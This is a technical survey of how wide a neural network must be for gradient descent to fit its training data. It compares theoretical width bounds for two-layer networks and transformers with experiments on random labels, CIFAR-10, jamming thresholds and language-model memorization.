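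The width condition rules out that the kernel matrix $K$ is singular everywhere. Because the network is an analytic function of its weights, as in Kawaguchi and Huang's proof, $K$ is then singular only for exceptional weights. Wang shows that gradient descent avoids those weights at every step, after an arbitrarily small rescaling of the blocks and for all but finitely many step sizes in the permitted range. If $\mu_s$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $K$ at step $s$, that step multiplies the loss by at most

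$$1-\frac{c\,\eta\,\mu_s}{n}$$

for some constant $c>0$.

Each $\mu_s$ is positive, but nothing keeps them from shrinking towards zero. If successive steps reduced the loss by $\frac14$, $\frac19$, $\frac1{16}$ and so on of its current value, the loss would keep falling but never drop below half its starting value. The toy network $aw$ from the first section behaves similarly when it approaches the trap at the origin, because its kernel stays positive but tends to zero. Only exceptional starting weights lead there, but Wang does not rule out that larger networks approach singular points from typical starting weights.

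If the gradient has norm $\epsilon$, the PL-type inequality bounds the loss by $n\epsilon^2/(2\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $K$ at that point. Without a lower bound on $\mu$, a small gradient does not guarantee a small loss. The inequality guarantees zero loss only at an exact stationary point where $K$ is nonsingular.

The weaker conclusion allows a step size that doesn't shrink as the network widens. Under a common initialization and some further scaling assumptions, the step size depends on the depth and the smaller dimension of each weight matrix rather than the largest width.

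Other theorems avoid a width condition in $n$ by assuming what a large width would normally guarantee. Aich, Aich and Wade (2025), in *From Sublinear to Linear*, prove exponential convergence if the kernel is well conditioned in a region around the starting weights and training stays in that region. In their experiments on two classes of MNIST digits, a network of width 1024 left the region at a step size of 0.001. Halving the step size reduced the measured movement of the weights from 1.870 to 0.158 and restored the theorem's conditions. Zheng, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Global Convergence and Error Propagation in Neural Gradient Flows*, cover networks of fixed width, but they use a preconditioned method instead of gradient descent. They assume that the network can closely approximate the exact solution at every stage, so how large it must be remains open.

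### Width conditions for transformers

A transformer processes a sequence of vectors called tokens. Its attention layers transform the tokens with a value matrix and take weighted averages of the results, using weights that the softmax function computes from trained query and key matrices. Most convergence theorems for transformers that give a width use arguments similar to the near-initialization arguments for ordinary networks.

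Wu, Chrysos and colleagues (2023), in *On the Convergence of Encoder-only Shallow Transformers*, train a model with one attention layer, a ReLU, an average over the tokens and a linear output. They report that a width of order $n^2$ is enough to reach zero squared loss under LeCun's or He's initialization. Replacing the attention layer with a ReLU layer raises the width they require to order $n^3$. As in Nguyen's proof, the output weights' part of the kernel reduces the loss, so the width must be at least $n$.

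The quadratic width seems to depend on how one scales the input to softmax. One condition in their general proposition is, up to constants,

$$\alpha^3\ \gtrsim\ n\,\|r(0)\|\,\Big(1+\tau^2\|W_V\|^2\big(\|W_Q\|^2+\|W_K\|^2\big)\Big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the smallest singular value of the last hidden layer's outputs, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are the query, key and value matrices, and $\tau$ multiplies the input to softmax. For tokens of fixed dimension, the matrices have norms of about $\sqrt m$, $\alpha$ is at most about $\sqrt m$, and $\|r(0)\|$ is about $\sqrt n$. With the usual $\tau=1/\sqrt m$, the bracket is of order $m$ and the condition requires $m\gtrsim n^3$. With $\tau=1/m$, the bracket stays constant, and the other conditions require $n^2$. But under that scaling the input to softmax vanishes as the width grows, so attention turns into a plain average of the tokens. By this count,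 the advantage over a ReLU layer disappears in the realistic case.

Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Gradient Descent for Shallow Transformers*, also object that the quadratic result relies on $d\ge n$. Their own theorem needs a number of attention heads that grows only like $\log n$, but it forces the weights to stay near their start by projecting them back after each step. The labels must come from a suitable function, and the average loss is guaranteed to fall only to a chosen $\varepsilon$. The number of heads is of order

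$$\frac{D^3+D\log n}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $D$ is the token dimension plus a logarithmic term. For tokens of dimension 64, a million examples and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the part with $\log n$ comes to about 90,000 heads, and the part with $D^3$ to at least 26 million. The bound does not depend on the length of the sequence, whereas comparable bounds for recurrent networks can grow exponentially with it.

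*Unraveling the Gradient Descent Dynamics of Transformers* (2024) requires the number of heads times the dimension of each head to be at least $n$ times the number of tokens per example. For 50,000 sequences of 100 tokens, that is five million. Training only the value matrices is then enough to reach a global minimum. If the query and key matrices are trained too, the theorem also requires either a start close to a solution or large output weights combined with small value matrices. The second option resembles the special starts that let ordinary networks converge at a width of $n$.

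| Result | Size of the transformer | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | width n², or n³ by the count above | zero loss |
| *Unraveling the Gradient Descent Dynamics of Transformers* | heads × dimension ≥ n × tokens | zero loss from special starts |
| Arda and colleagues | heads of order log n, times D³/ε² at most | loss ε for suitable labels |
| Wang | last feedforward block wider than nd | small gradient |
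| Petit and colleagues | infinitely many heads | global minimum if training converges |

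## What width is necessary?

The only general lower bound on width comes from counting parameters. Fitting arbitrary real labels takes about $n$ parameters, and a two-layer network has that many at a width of about $n/d$. Most convergence theorems for ordinary starting weights require a much larger width, and nobody has shown that gradient descent needs the extra width. Gradient descent fails at every width on some data sets, but in the known examples either the starting weights are very small or the inputs all lie on one line. A width condition therefore needs to specify the starting weights it assumes.

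### Counting parameters

A network's predictions on $n$ examples form a vector with $n$ coordinates. If the network has $p<n$ parameters, the vectors it can produce fill no volume in $n$-dimensional space, just as a curve covers no area in a plane. For labels from a continuous distribution, the chance that any setting of the weights fits them exactly is then zero, whatever the training method. In a ReLU network, the lowest possible loss is also positive for almost all labels. (That last step depends on the activation. The function $a\sin(wx)$ has only two parameters, but for almost any choice of $n$ inputs it can come arbitrarily close to any $n$ labels.)

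A two-layer ReLU network has $m(d+1)$ weights, but each neuron contributes only $d$ useful parameters, because multiplying its hidden weights by a positive number and dividing its output weight by the same number leaves the output unchanged. The network therefore needs at least $n/d$ neurons, which is 500 for 50,000 examples with 100 coordinates each. Deeper networks also have $m^2$ weights between neighbouring hidden layers, so three hidden layers of about 135 neurons each give the same number of parameters. When $d$ is small, a deep network needs at least on the order of $\sqrt n$ neurons per layer.

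With fewer than $n$ parameters, the tangent kernel matrix $K=JJ^\top$ is also singular at every setting of the weights $\theta$, so some nonzero vector $v$ satisfies $J^\top v=0$. If the labels make the error vector $r$ at $\theta$ equal to $v$, the gradient $J^\top r$ is zero even though the loss is positive, and gradient descent started at $\theta$ never moves. With $n$ or more parameters, this can happen only at weights where $K$ is singular.

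For random inputs, counting parameters gives an accurate estimate of the necessary width, at least for the linearized network. In Montanari and Zhong's simulations, that network's training error fell to zero just as the number of parameters passed $n$.

$K$ can be singular at some weight settings even when the network has $n$ parameters. *Zero Loss Guarantees and Explicit Minimizers for Generic Overparametrized Deep Learning Networks* (2025) describes wide networks in which adding layers creates new settings where $J$ loses rank. A small example is a network that multiplies its input by $w_1w_2\cdots w_L$, whose gradient vanishes when at least two of the weights are zero. With two layers this happens only at the origin, but with three layers it happens along all three coordinate axes.

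### Why classification can need fewer parameters

A classifier has to get only the signs of its predictions right, which is easier than matching numerical labels because many prediction vectors have the same signs. Thomas Cover quantified the difference in 1965 for a linear model with $p$ fixed features. Such a model can match arbitrary numerical labels for at most $p$ examples, but it can produce exactly half of all possible binary labelings of $2p$ examples in general position.

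For random labels, the saving in this model is therefore only a factor of two. A network of fixed depth that can fit all $2^n$ labelings still needs $n$ parameters, up to a logarithmic factor. Fitting labels that follow a pattern can take far fewer. If a hyperplane through the origin separates the two classes, $d$ weights classify any number of examples correctly, which is why a width that grows only like $\log n$ is enough in the margin theorems.

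### Bad basins disappear at a width of n

Other lower bounds concern the shape of the loss as a function of the weights. Li, Ding and Sun (2018), in *On the Benefit of Width for Neural Networks*, define a basin as a bounded region where the loss is lower than at all nearby points outside it, and call a basin bad if it contains no global minimum. They prove that no bad basins exist if the last hidden layer has at least $n$ neurons. The other layers can have any width, the activation can be any continuous function, and the loss can be any convex function of the predictions. The inputs only have to differ from one another in some coordinate.

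The proof uses the $n$-by-$m$ matrix of the last hidden layer's outputs. If its rank is $n$, the output weights alone can produce any predictions. The loss is convex in those weights, so changing only them can steadily lower the loss to its lowest possible value. If the rank is lower, an arbitrarily small change in the hidden weights raises it to $n$ for activations such as the sigmoid. No such change works for $\sigma(z)=z^k$ with one-dimensional inputs, because every neuron's outputs are then multiples of the same list of numbers. Li and colleagues treat the remaining activations as limits of activations for which the argument works, and show that no bad basin can appear in the limit.

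The guarantee fails with $n-1$ neurons. For any $n$ distinct one-dimensional inputs, Li and colleagues construct labels and a two-layer network of width $n-1$ whose loss has a bad basin. This network has $2(n-1)$ weights, so bad basins can exist even with more parameters than examples. But $n/d$ equals $n$ when inputs are one-dimensional, so the example does not show that networks with high-dimensional inputs need $n$ neurons.

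### Bad local minima exist at any width

The same three researchers showed a year later that width does not remove all bad local minima. Ding, Li and Sun (2019), in *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations*, refuted a classical theorem that had claimed otherwise for two-layer sigmoid networks with at least $n$ neurons. Their examples cover several cases:

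| Activation | Network | Inputs | Labels with a bad minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| smooth, such as tanh or softplus | any depth, at least two neurons in the last hidden layer | almost any, with d below order √n | specially chosen |
| sigmoid | two layers, at least n neurons | almost any, one-dimensional, n ≥ 5 | a set of positive volume |
| ReLU and similar | any width | almost any | almost any |

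With only one or two examples, a wide class of activations has no bad local minima. They appear from three examples on.

The two results are compatible because a bad local minimum can lie on a flat region of the loss surface rather than in a basin. A path can then leave that region and eventually reach lower loss without the loss ever rising, apart from an arbitrarily small increase at the start.

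Narrow networks have worse minima than wider ones. In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Safran and Shamir (2017) trained networks of $k$ neurons on Gaussian inputs labeled by another network of the same size, so a perfect fit exists. They gave a computer-assisted proof that bad local minima can still occur for every $k$ from 6 to 20. In their experiments, training often ended in such a minimum, and did so more often as $k$ grew. Adding a few neurons made these minima much rarer. This suggests that a network just large enough to represent the answer can be too small for gradient descent to find it. The result does not give a minimum width in terms of $n$, because the loss is an average over all possible inputs.

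### Why the loss surface does not settle the question

Gradient descent can fail even when the loss has no bad basins. The smallest case is one ReLU neuron with output $a\max(0,w)$, trained on the input 1 with label 1. It has one neuron for one example, so its loss has no bad basins by the theorem of Li and colleagues. If $w$ starts negative, the neuron is inactive and the gradient is zero, so neither weight changes. If $w$ starts positive but $a$ is negative and larger than $w$ in absolute value, gradient flow brings $w$ to zero before $a$ can change sign, and the neuron becomes inactive. When both weights start as standard Gaussians, these two cases have probabilities $\frac12$ and $\frac18$, so training fails with probability $\frac58$.

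Gradient descent can also succeed when bad local minima exist. ReLU networks have such minima for almost all data sets, but the near-initialization theorems prove that gradient descent still brings very wide ReLU networks to zero loss. In those theorems, the random initial weights are close to weights that fit the data perfectly, so bad minima elsewhere do not matter. Ding and colleagues say that their result does not mean wide networks are hard to train.

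No minimum width is necessary for the gradient to become small. *Convergence Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks via Generalized Lipschitz Smoothness* (Mu and Klabjan, 2026) proves this for smooth activations at any width and depth, from any starting weights and on any data, if the steps are small enough. For a network with $L$ layers, the paper's bound on the smallest squared gradient in the first $T$ steps is of order $T^{-1/L}$. With ten layers, lowering that bound tenfold takes $10^{10}$ times as many steps. The width can therefore only affect which stationary point training approaches.

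Wang shows that the bad stationary points of wide networks lie in a set of zero volume. This does not prove that gradient descent avoids them, because gradient descent can reach a set of zero volume from every starting point, as it does with the minimum of $x^2$.

### Small starting weights can defeat any width

Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, proved that gradient flow can fail on three training examples however many ReLU neurons the network has. They train both layers from weights of size $s/\sqrt m$ per neuron, where $m$ is the number of neurons and $s$ is small. The absolute value of each output weight is initially at least the length of its neuron's hidden weight vector. The network's initial output is then at most of order $s^2/\sqrt m$, compared with order one under LeCun's scheme.

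While the output is close to zero, the errors are close to $-y$. A neuron with hidden weights $w$ and output weight $a$ then obeys

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=aD,\qquad\frac{da}{dt}=w\cdot D,\qquad D=\frac1n\sum_{\text{active }k}y_kx_k .$$

For the ratio $u=w/a$, this gives

$$\frac{du}{dt}=D-(u\cdot D)\,u .$$

A neuron's size does not affect how fast it turns, but growing from size $s$ to order one takes time of order $\log(1/s)$. If $s$ is small enough, the neurons finish turning towards a few directions before any of them has grown enough to affect the output. Boursier and Flammarion call this phase early alignment.

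Their data look like three points on a V. For example, let the inputs be $(-0.9,1)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.9,1)$, with labels 1, 0.1 and 1. The second coordinate acts as a bias. Two neurons can fit these points exactly, one for each arm of the V. But during early alignment, all neurons with positive output weights turn towards the same direction, except those that are inactive on all three points, which never move. A neuron pointing in that direction is active on all three points, so together the neurons compute a linear function. They then grow until they reach the best linear fit, which predicts 0.7 everywhere and leaves absolute errors of $0.3$, $0.6$ and $0.3$.

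A new neuron with a positive output weight that was active only on the two left points would lower the loss. A wide network had many such neurons at the start, but their directions changed during alignment, and none are still active on only those points. Neurons with negative output weights can only increase the loss from this fit. The weights therefore converge exponentially fast to a fit with positive loss, because a version of the PL inequality holds around it.

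The failure is visible in the kernel $K$, which has rank at most 2 for three examples because every active neuron is now linear on the data and the inputs have two coordinates. Adding neurons does not raise this bound. The threshold for $s$ depends on the data but not on $m$, so the failure persists even with infinitely many neurons. According to Boursier and Flammarion, this does not contradict the global convergence theorem of Chizat and Bach, which needs either a differentiable activation or infinitely many data points.

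The same three examples are easy to fit in the near-initialization regime. With the inputs scaled to length one, $\lambda_0$ is about 0.11, so the theorem of Du and colleagues guarantees zero loss for a wide enough network. So whether any width is enough for these data depends on the size of the starting weights.

### More examples can stop a wide network from fitting

The same failure occurs with ordinary noisy data, not just with three points chosen to cause it, once there are enough examples. *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2024) considers labels that are a linear function of the input plus random noise. If $n$ is at least of order $d^3\log d$ and the starting scale is at most of order $1/d$, gradient flow ends close to the ordinary least-squares fit at any width. The network fits almost none of the noise, even when it is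 wide enough to fit every label. This helps it predict new data.

More examples cause this by averaging out the noise in $D$. For every direction of a neuron, $D$ differs from its expected value by at most order $\sqrt{d\log n/n}$. Once this difference is small, the neurons have only two directions to align with, one for each sign of the output weight. In the final network, each group of neurons is active on its own half of the data and linear there, so the kernel has rank at most $2d$. With few examples, many more directions remain, on the order of $2^n$ when the inputs are perpendicular. This is consistent with the result of Dana and colleagues that networks fit nearly perpendicular inputs from starting weights of any overall scale.

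The theorem makes strong assumptions. The inputs must be symmetrically distributed and avoid a band around the hyperplane where the linear function is zero, and each output weight must start at least twice as large as its neuron's hidden weights. The experiments drop the band and the condition on the output weights. Boursier and Flammarion trained 10,000 neurons on Gaussian inputs with $d=5$ until convergence. The networks fitted the labels of small training sets perfectly but stopped doing so at about 3,000 examples, where they had about 17 useful parameters per example. With 500 examples, 69% of the neurons pointed clearly away from the least-squares direction, while with 5,000, 91% were closely aligned with it.

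Large training steps can also prevent a perfect fit, as Qiao and colleagues argued in 2024 for one-dimensional inputs. However, Boursier and Flammarion saw the same failure with very small steps, and also with the smooth activation GELU and with Adam, which their theorem does not cover. These experiments used very small starting weights. In the main one, the hidden weights started about 14,000 times smaller than under LeCun's initialization scheme.

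### A failure under He's initialization

A wide network can also get stuck from weights of the usual size. Holzmüller and Steinwart (2020), in *Training Two-Layer ReLU Networks with Gradient Descent is Inconsistent*, use He's initialization with biases that start at zero, which is the default in the software libraries TensorFlow and Keras. Their inputs are single numbers, and the network is

$$f(x)=c+\sum_{r=1}^m a_r\,\sigma(w_rx+b_r).$$

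Neuron $r$ bends the function at $x=-b_r/w_r$. With zero biases, all the bends start at $x=0$, so the network is initially a straight line on each side of zero. Training has to move some bends to points among the examples to fit data that don't follow a straight line on each side.

In a wide network the bends hardly move. For suitable data, Holzmüller and Steinwart prove that no bias moves further than about $m^{-3/2}$ during training. The smallest of $m$ random hidden weights is typically about $1/m$, so even the bend that moves furthest stays within about $m^{-1/2}$ of zero. A bend can reach the examples only if some hidden weight is as small as $m^{-3/2}$, which happens among $m$ neurons with probability about $m\cdot m^{-3/2}=m^{-1/2}$. The probability of failure therefore tends to 1 as the network gets wider.

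In one example, the inputs 1, 2 and 3 have labels 1, −2 and 1, and the inputs −1, −2 and −3 have the opposite labels. The best straight line on each side of zero is zero everywhere, so a network that is linear on each side cannot bring the average loss (with the usual factor $\frac12$) below 1, which is the loss of a network that always outputs zero. Six neurons are enough to fit all six points perfectly.

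The cause is again low kernel rank. At initialization, the derivative of the output with respect to any parameter is a constant plus a multiple of $x$ on each side of zero, so it is a combination of four fixed functions of $x$. The kernel matrix for the six examples therefore has rank at most 4, even though the network has $3m+1$ parameters. This makes $\lambda_0$ zero, so theorems that require it to be positive don't apply. Random initial biases would put the bends at different values of $x$ and make $\lambda_0$ positive.

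The proof requires the best straight line on each side to pass through the origin, or close to it if the network is wide. Adding three suitable points gives any one-dimensional data set this property, as long as no input is zero, so the requirement is less restrictive than it sounds. The result also holds for inputs with many coordinates if they all lie on one line through the origin, but it does not cover inputs that point in many different directions.

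### Extra neurons can slow training down

Even when a wider network reaches zero loss, it can take longer than a narrow one. Xu and Du (2023), in *Over-Parameterization Exponentially Slows Down Gradient Descent for Learning a Single Neuron*, train a sum of $m$ ReLU neurons to imitate one ReLU neuron, with the loss averaged over Gaussian inputs. With $m=1$, the loss falls exponentially, so making it ten times lower takes a fixed number of extra steps. With $m\ge2$ and tiny random starting weights, the loss falls only like $t^{-3}$, where $t$ is the number of steps, and Xu and Du prove that it cannot fall faster. Making it ten times lower then takes about 2.2 times as many steps in total.

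To see why, suppose two neurons point at a small angle $\theta$ on either side of $v$ and their weights add up to $v$. Their sum differs from the target neuron only on inputs in a thin wedge, which contains a fraction of order $\theta$ of all inputs. The error there is of order $\theta$, so the average squared error is of order $\theta^3$. The gradient that closes the angle is then of order $\theta^2$, so $\theta$ follows an equation of the form $d\theta/dt=-c\,\theta^2$ and shrinks like $1/t$. The squared gradient is only of order $\mathcal L^{4/3}$, so no PL inequality can hold near the minimum.

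On a finite training set, this slow phase should end once no example lies in the wedge, because the remaining problem is linear. The theorem therefore does not give a width at which training fails. It also requires starting weights smaller than $m^{-4226}$ (about $10^{-1272}$ for two neurons), up to factors that depend on $d$ and $v$.

### Worst-case hardness

Computational complexity gives another kind of lower bound, which applies to all efficient training methods. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1989 that training a network of just three threshold neurons is NP-complete, and the 2018 results from the first section show that training small ReLU networks is also hard.

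These results concern particular small networks and specially built data, and they do not show that the necessary width grows with $n$. The hardness also disappears once the network is wide enough for the purpose-built algorithms mentioned in the first section. Gradient descent may therefore still succeed on well-spread data with barely more than $n$ parameters, even if no efficient method can do so on all data.

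### Does standard initialization need more than the counting bound?

For well-spread data and networks of fixed depth, no theorem up to 2026 appears to show that gradient descent from standard starting weights needs more than order $n$ parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors. Such a theorem would have to show that, with substantial probability, gradient descent gets stuck at high training loss on somewhat narrower networks that still have enough parameters to fit the labels.

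The known exceptions lie outside that case. Exactly perpendicular inputs require on the order of $\log n$ neurons, although counting gives a minimum of only one, and deep linear networks with Gaussian weights need a width almost proportional to their depth. In the six-point example, no width makes success likely.

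## How do the bounds compare with real training?

In experiments, the number of parameters that gradient descent needs to fit random labels grows in proportion to the number of examples. The ratio depends on the data, the loss and the length of training. For random points in two classes, a network can fit nearly three examples per parameter, while randomly labelled images take more than one parameter each. Most convergence theorems require far more parameters. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, published formulas give widths from 16 neurons to about $10^{28}$, partly because they cover different networks.

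### The formulas for CIFAR-10

For CIFAR-10, $n=50{,}000$ and $d=3{,}072$. The table leaves out constants and powers of $1/\lambda_0$.

| Formula | Neurons | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| n⁶ | 1.6 × 10²⁸ | Du and colleagues: ReLU, hidden layer trained |
| n⁴ | 6.3 × 10¹⁸ | Song and Yang: the same network |
| n² | 2.5 × 10⁹ | Munteanu and colleagues: ReLU, paired neurons that cancel at the start |
| n²/d | 810,000 | Oymak and Soltanolkotabi: smooth activation, hidden layer trained, well-spread inputs |
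| n log n | 540,000 | a well-conditioned kernel at the start, or training of the output layer only |
| n^(5/3)/d | 22,000 | Song and colleagues: smooth activation, both layers trained, small output weights |
| n/d | 16 | Montanari and Zhong: smooth activation, random inputs, enlarged output |

The first row is still too low because it omits the factor $1/\lambda_0^4$, which is at least 16 for this network since $\lambda_0$ is at most $\frac12$.

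The width of 22,000 is not valid for this data set, because the theorem behind it assumes that $n$ is at least of order $d^2$, which is 9.4 million here, and its proof requires at least as many neurons as examples. The width of 16 requires an output scale $\kappa$ of about $\sqrt n\approx 224$, which keeps the network close to its linearization.

The $n^2/d$ row assumes that the images spread evenly over all 3,072 directions. The underlying condition contains $n\|X\|^2$, and for inputs of length one, $\|X\|^2$ is $n$ times the share of the total squared length along the strongest direction. If that share is 10%, the width rises from 810,000 to 250 million. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours, so much of the squared length does lie along a few directions.

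All of these formulas assume a single output. With the squared loss and one output for each of the ten classes, the network must match 500,000 numbers, and the counting bound rises from 17 neurons to 163.

Nobody can test the larger width conditions directly on data of this size. Tsipory and colleagues had to cut the data to ten images to meet their own condition in an experiment. A network with $n^2/d$ neurons, however, would have 2.5 billion weights, which current hardware can train.

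### Random labels on CIFAR-10

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues gave the best-known evidence that ordinary networks can fit arbitrary labels. They replaced the label of every CIFAR-10 image with a random one of the ten classes and trained several standard networks by stochastic gradient descent with momentum. They cropped the images to 28 × 28 pixels, so $d$ was 2,352.

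| Network | Parameters | Parameters per image | Random labels fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 33 | 100% |
| three hidden layers of 512 | 1,735,178 | 35 | 100% |
| small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 28 | 99.82% |
| one hidden layer of 512 | 1,209,866 | 24 | 99.34% |

The paper's text describes the last two networks as reaching zero loss, but at these accuracies they misclassify 90 and 330 images. The cause may be the training schedule rather than the width. The step size fell by 5% after each pass through the data, so even endless training would amount to only 20 passes at the initial step size.

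A width of 512 is about a thousandth of $n\log n$. It is also well below $n$, so training only the output weights could not fit arbitrary numerical labels, and the hidden layer probably had to change. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the images with random pixels, the loss started to fall sooner than with real images and random labels. They suggest that random images are easier to distinguish because they are further apart. In the theorems, $\lambda_0$ measures this separation.

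The earlier estimate of a million parameters for CIFAR-10 comes from these experiments. Bombari and colleagues also cite them for an estimate of 24 million parameters for 1.2 million ImageNet images, again about 20 per image. The ImageNet estimate is too optimistic for a perfect fit, because the network fitted only 95.20% of the random labels and got about 61,000 images wrong. Zhang and colleagues had not tuned the training for random labels and thought that doing so would probably close the gap. They also did not look for the smallest network that works, so 20 parameters per image is not a minimum.

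### Where training starts to succeed on random points

Finding the smallest width that works requires shrinking the network until training fails. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi did this for two-layer networks, using $n=100$ and $n=200$ random points on a sphere with Gaussian labels. They varied both the width $m$ and the input dimension $d$, whereas Du and colleagues varied only the width. For each pair, they ran ten independent trials of gradient descent from the initialization in their theorems, each for up to 15,000 steps. They counted a trial as a success if the length of the error vector fell below 0.25% of the length of the label vector.

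Gradient descent began to succeed almost exactly where the number of parameters $md$ passed $n$, for both softplus and ReLU. The match was closer for 200 examples than for 100. With $n=200$ and $d=20$, this threshold is about 10 neurons. Ignoring constant factors, the paper's theorems require 2,000 neurons for softplus and 200,000 for ReLU, and a bound of $n^6$ would require $6.4\times10^{13}$.

An experiment like this measures typical behaviour on one kind of data. Ten successful runs at a given width give little information about rare failures, since a method that fails a quarter of the time still succeeds ten times in a row about one time in 18. Going from 100 to 200 examples doubles $n$ and multiplies $n\log n$ by 2.3, so it is hard to distinguish growth proportional to $n$ from growth proportional to $n\log n$. Random points also almost never form the special arrangements, such as inputs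 on a single line, for which gradient descent can fail at every width.

Oymak and Soltanolkotabi warn that worst-case data may behave differently. They give the example of two identical inputs with different labels, which no network can fit, however many parameters it has.

### Fitting more examples than parameters

Classification takes fewer parameters. In *The jamming transition as a paradigm to understand the loss landscape*, Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2018) placed random points on a sphere and randomly labeled them $\pm1$. They started with a ReLU network large enough to classify every point correctly, then reduced its width at fixed depth until training failed.

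With the logistic loss and a million steps of stochastic gradient descent, the smallest sufficient number of parameters grew in proportion to $n$ and hardly depended on the depth or the input dimension. It did depend on the length of training. With much shorter training and many examples, some errors always remained, so there was no threshold. A measured minimum width therefore applies only to a given number of steps.

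They located the threshold more precisely with a squared hinge loss, $\frac12\max(0,\frac12-yf(x))^2$, which is exactly zero once the output has the right sign and a size of at least $\frac12$. They trained networks of about 8,000 parameters for ten million steps with Adam. The loss reached zero with up to 2.8 examples per parameter and stayed positive above 2.9. At 2.8 examples per parameter, a network with five hidden layers of about 40 neurons each can memorize about 22,000 random labels.

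By Cover's count, the linearization of a network with $p$ parameters can match random labels on about $2p$ examples and almost never on many more. A network that fits $2.8p$ examples must therefore have moved far enough from initialization for its gradients to change substantially. Theorems that rely on the network staying close to its linearization cannot reach this threshold, even with better estimates.

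### A physical argument for order n parameters

Geiger and colleagues also explain why bad minima should disappear once the number of parameters exceeds a multiple of $n$. Their argument comes from the physics of jamming, in which particles packed densely enough lock into a solid.

Let $p$ be the number of parameters and $u$ the number of examples whose hinge loss is still positive. Write $\Delta_i=\frac12-y_if(x_i)$ for the shortfall of such an example. The matrix of second derivatives of the average loss is

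$$\frac1n\sum_{\Delta_i>0}\nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^\top\;-\;\frac1n\sum_{\Delta_i>0}\Delta_i\,y_i\,\nabla^2f(x_i).$$

The first sum never curves downward, and it is flat in at least $p-u$ independent directions. Suppose the second part curves downward in $cp$ directions, for some fraction $c$. If $cp>u$, the two sets of directions must overlap, because together they have more than $p$ dimensions. The loss decreases along a shared direction, so the point is not a minimum. Since $u$ is at most $n$, no bad minimum can exist once $p>n/c$.

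For tanh networks, Geiger and colleagues measured $c\approx0.43$, which gives a limit of about $2.3n$ parameters. For ReLU networks, $c$ is about $\frac12$, but the kinks can stabilize up to another quarter of the directions, which raises the limit to $4n$ parameters. For CIFAR-10 with two classes, that is a two-layer network with about 65 neurons.

The argument is not a proof, because it relies on measured values of $c$ and assumes that almost every parameter continues to affect the output during training. The three-point example of Boursier and Flammarion violates that assumption, because all the active neurons end up computing linear functions on the data. But the argument does not require the weights to stay near their starting values, and it gives the order of growth that the experiments found.

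### Images, real labels and depth

Real labels are easier to fit than random ones. In *A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects generalization in deep learning*, Spigler, Geiger and colleagues (2018) repeated the measurement on MNIST handwritten digits, labeled odd or even. They reduced each image to its ten most important components so that the first layer would not contain most of the weights. The networks needed far fewer parameters than for random data, and the number grew more slowly with $n$. Spigler and colleagues say it might even level off. This agrees with the margin theorems, in which the required width barely grows with $n$ if the labels follow a suitable pattern.

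In *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?* (2024), Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues took measurements at a larger scale. They trained a network on a small sample, then retrained it from new random weights on larger and larger samples until it could no longer fit every example. After a failure, they tried three more random starts. They checked that the gradient was small and that the loss had no downward curvature, to confirm that training had reached a minimum. Most of their tests used a synthetic dataset of 20 million images in ten classes.

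With random labels, the number of images a network could fit again grew about linearly with its number of parameters, but was well below it. This seems to conflict with the 2.8 examples per parameter that Geiger and colleagues found, but the data are very different. Photographs contain many nearly redundant pixels, so many first-layer weights may be nearly redundant too. When Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues replaced the images with Gaussian noise, both fully connected and convolutional networks could fit more examples. With the correct labels, convolutional networks fitted more images than they had parameters, but fully connected ones did not.

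The two groups also disagree about depth. For fully connected networks on random points, Geiger and colleagues found that only the total number of parameters mattered. For image networks, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found that adding parameters through extra layers increased the number of examples fitted more than adding the same number through extra width, even with random labels. Both results differ from the theorems for deep ReLU networks, which require a width that grows like $L^{12}$. Going from two to five hidden layers raises $L$ from 3 to 6 and multiplies $L^{12}$ by 4,096. In the experiment with 8,000 parameters, the same change reduced the width from about 63 to about 40 neurons (the input dimension shrank too).

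Training on random batches did not make fitting harder either. Zou and Gu's theorem requires a much wider network for stochastic than for full gradient descent, but Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found that stochastic gradient descent fitted more examples when the labels were correct. This advantage disappeared when the labels were random.

Small transformers show roughly the same linear growth. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) trained them on random sequences with random targets from a vocabulary of 115 symbols, and found that each additional parameter stored about 0.78 bits. Since a random target carries 6.8 bits, that is nearly nine parameters per example. This figure describes what training achieved on the tested data sizes, and such a transformer might be able to store more.

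### Language models

None of these theorems describes how developers pretrain a large language model. The convergence theorems for arbitrary labels require at least as many parameters as examples. A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, so each token of the training text is in effect one example. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, or nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter.

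Such a model cannot memorize its training text. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reports that GPT-style models trained on random bit strings store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, 8 billion parameters hold about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per training token. On real text, the study's models memorized individual samples until they reached their capacity, then began to learn general patterns instead. The paper extrapolates that most modern language models train on too much data for anyone to tell reliably whether an average piece of text was included.

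The lowest possible pretraining loss is positive at any width, because the training data contain identical inputs with different labels. For example, many documents begin with the same word and continue differently. A theorem about pretraining would have to show that gradient descent gets close to this minimum when the model has far fewer parameters than there are training tokens.

Fine-tuning is closer to the setting of the theorems, because a developer may train a model with billions of parameters on the same few thousand examples repeatedly until the loss is almost zero. But the weights start from the pretrained model, so theorems that assume independent Gaussian starting weights do not cover this case.
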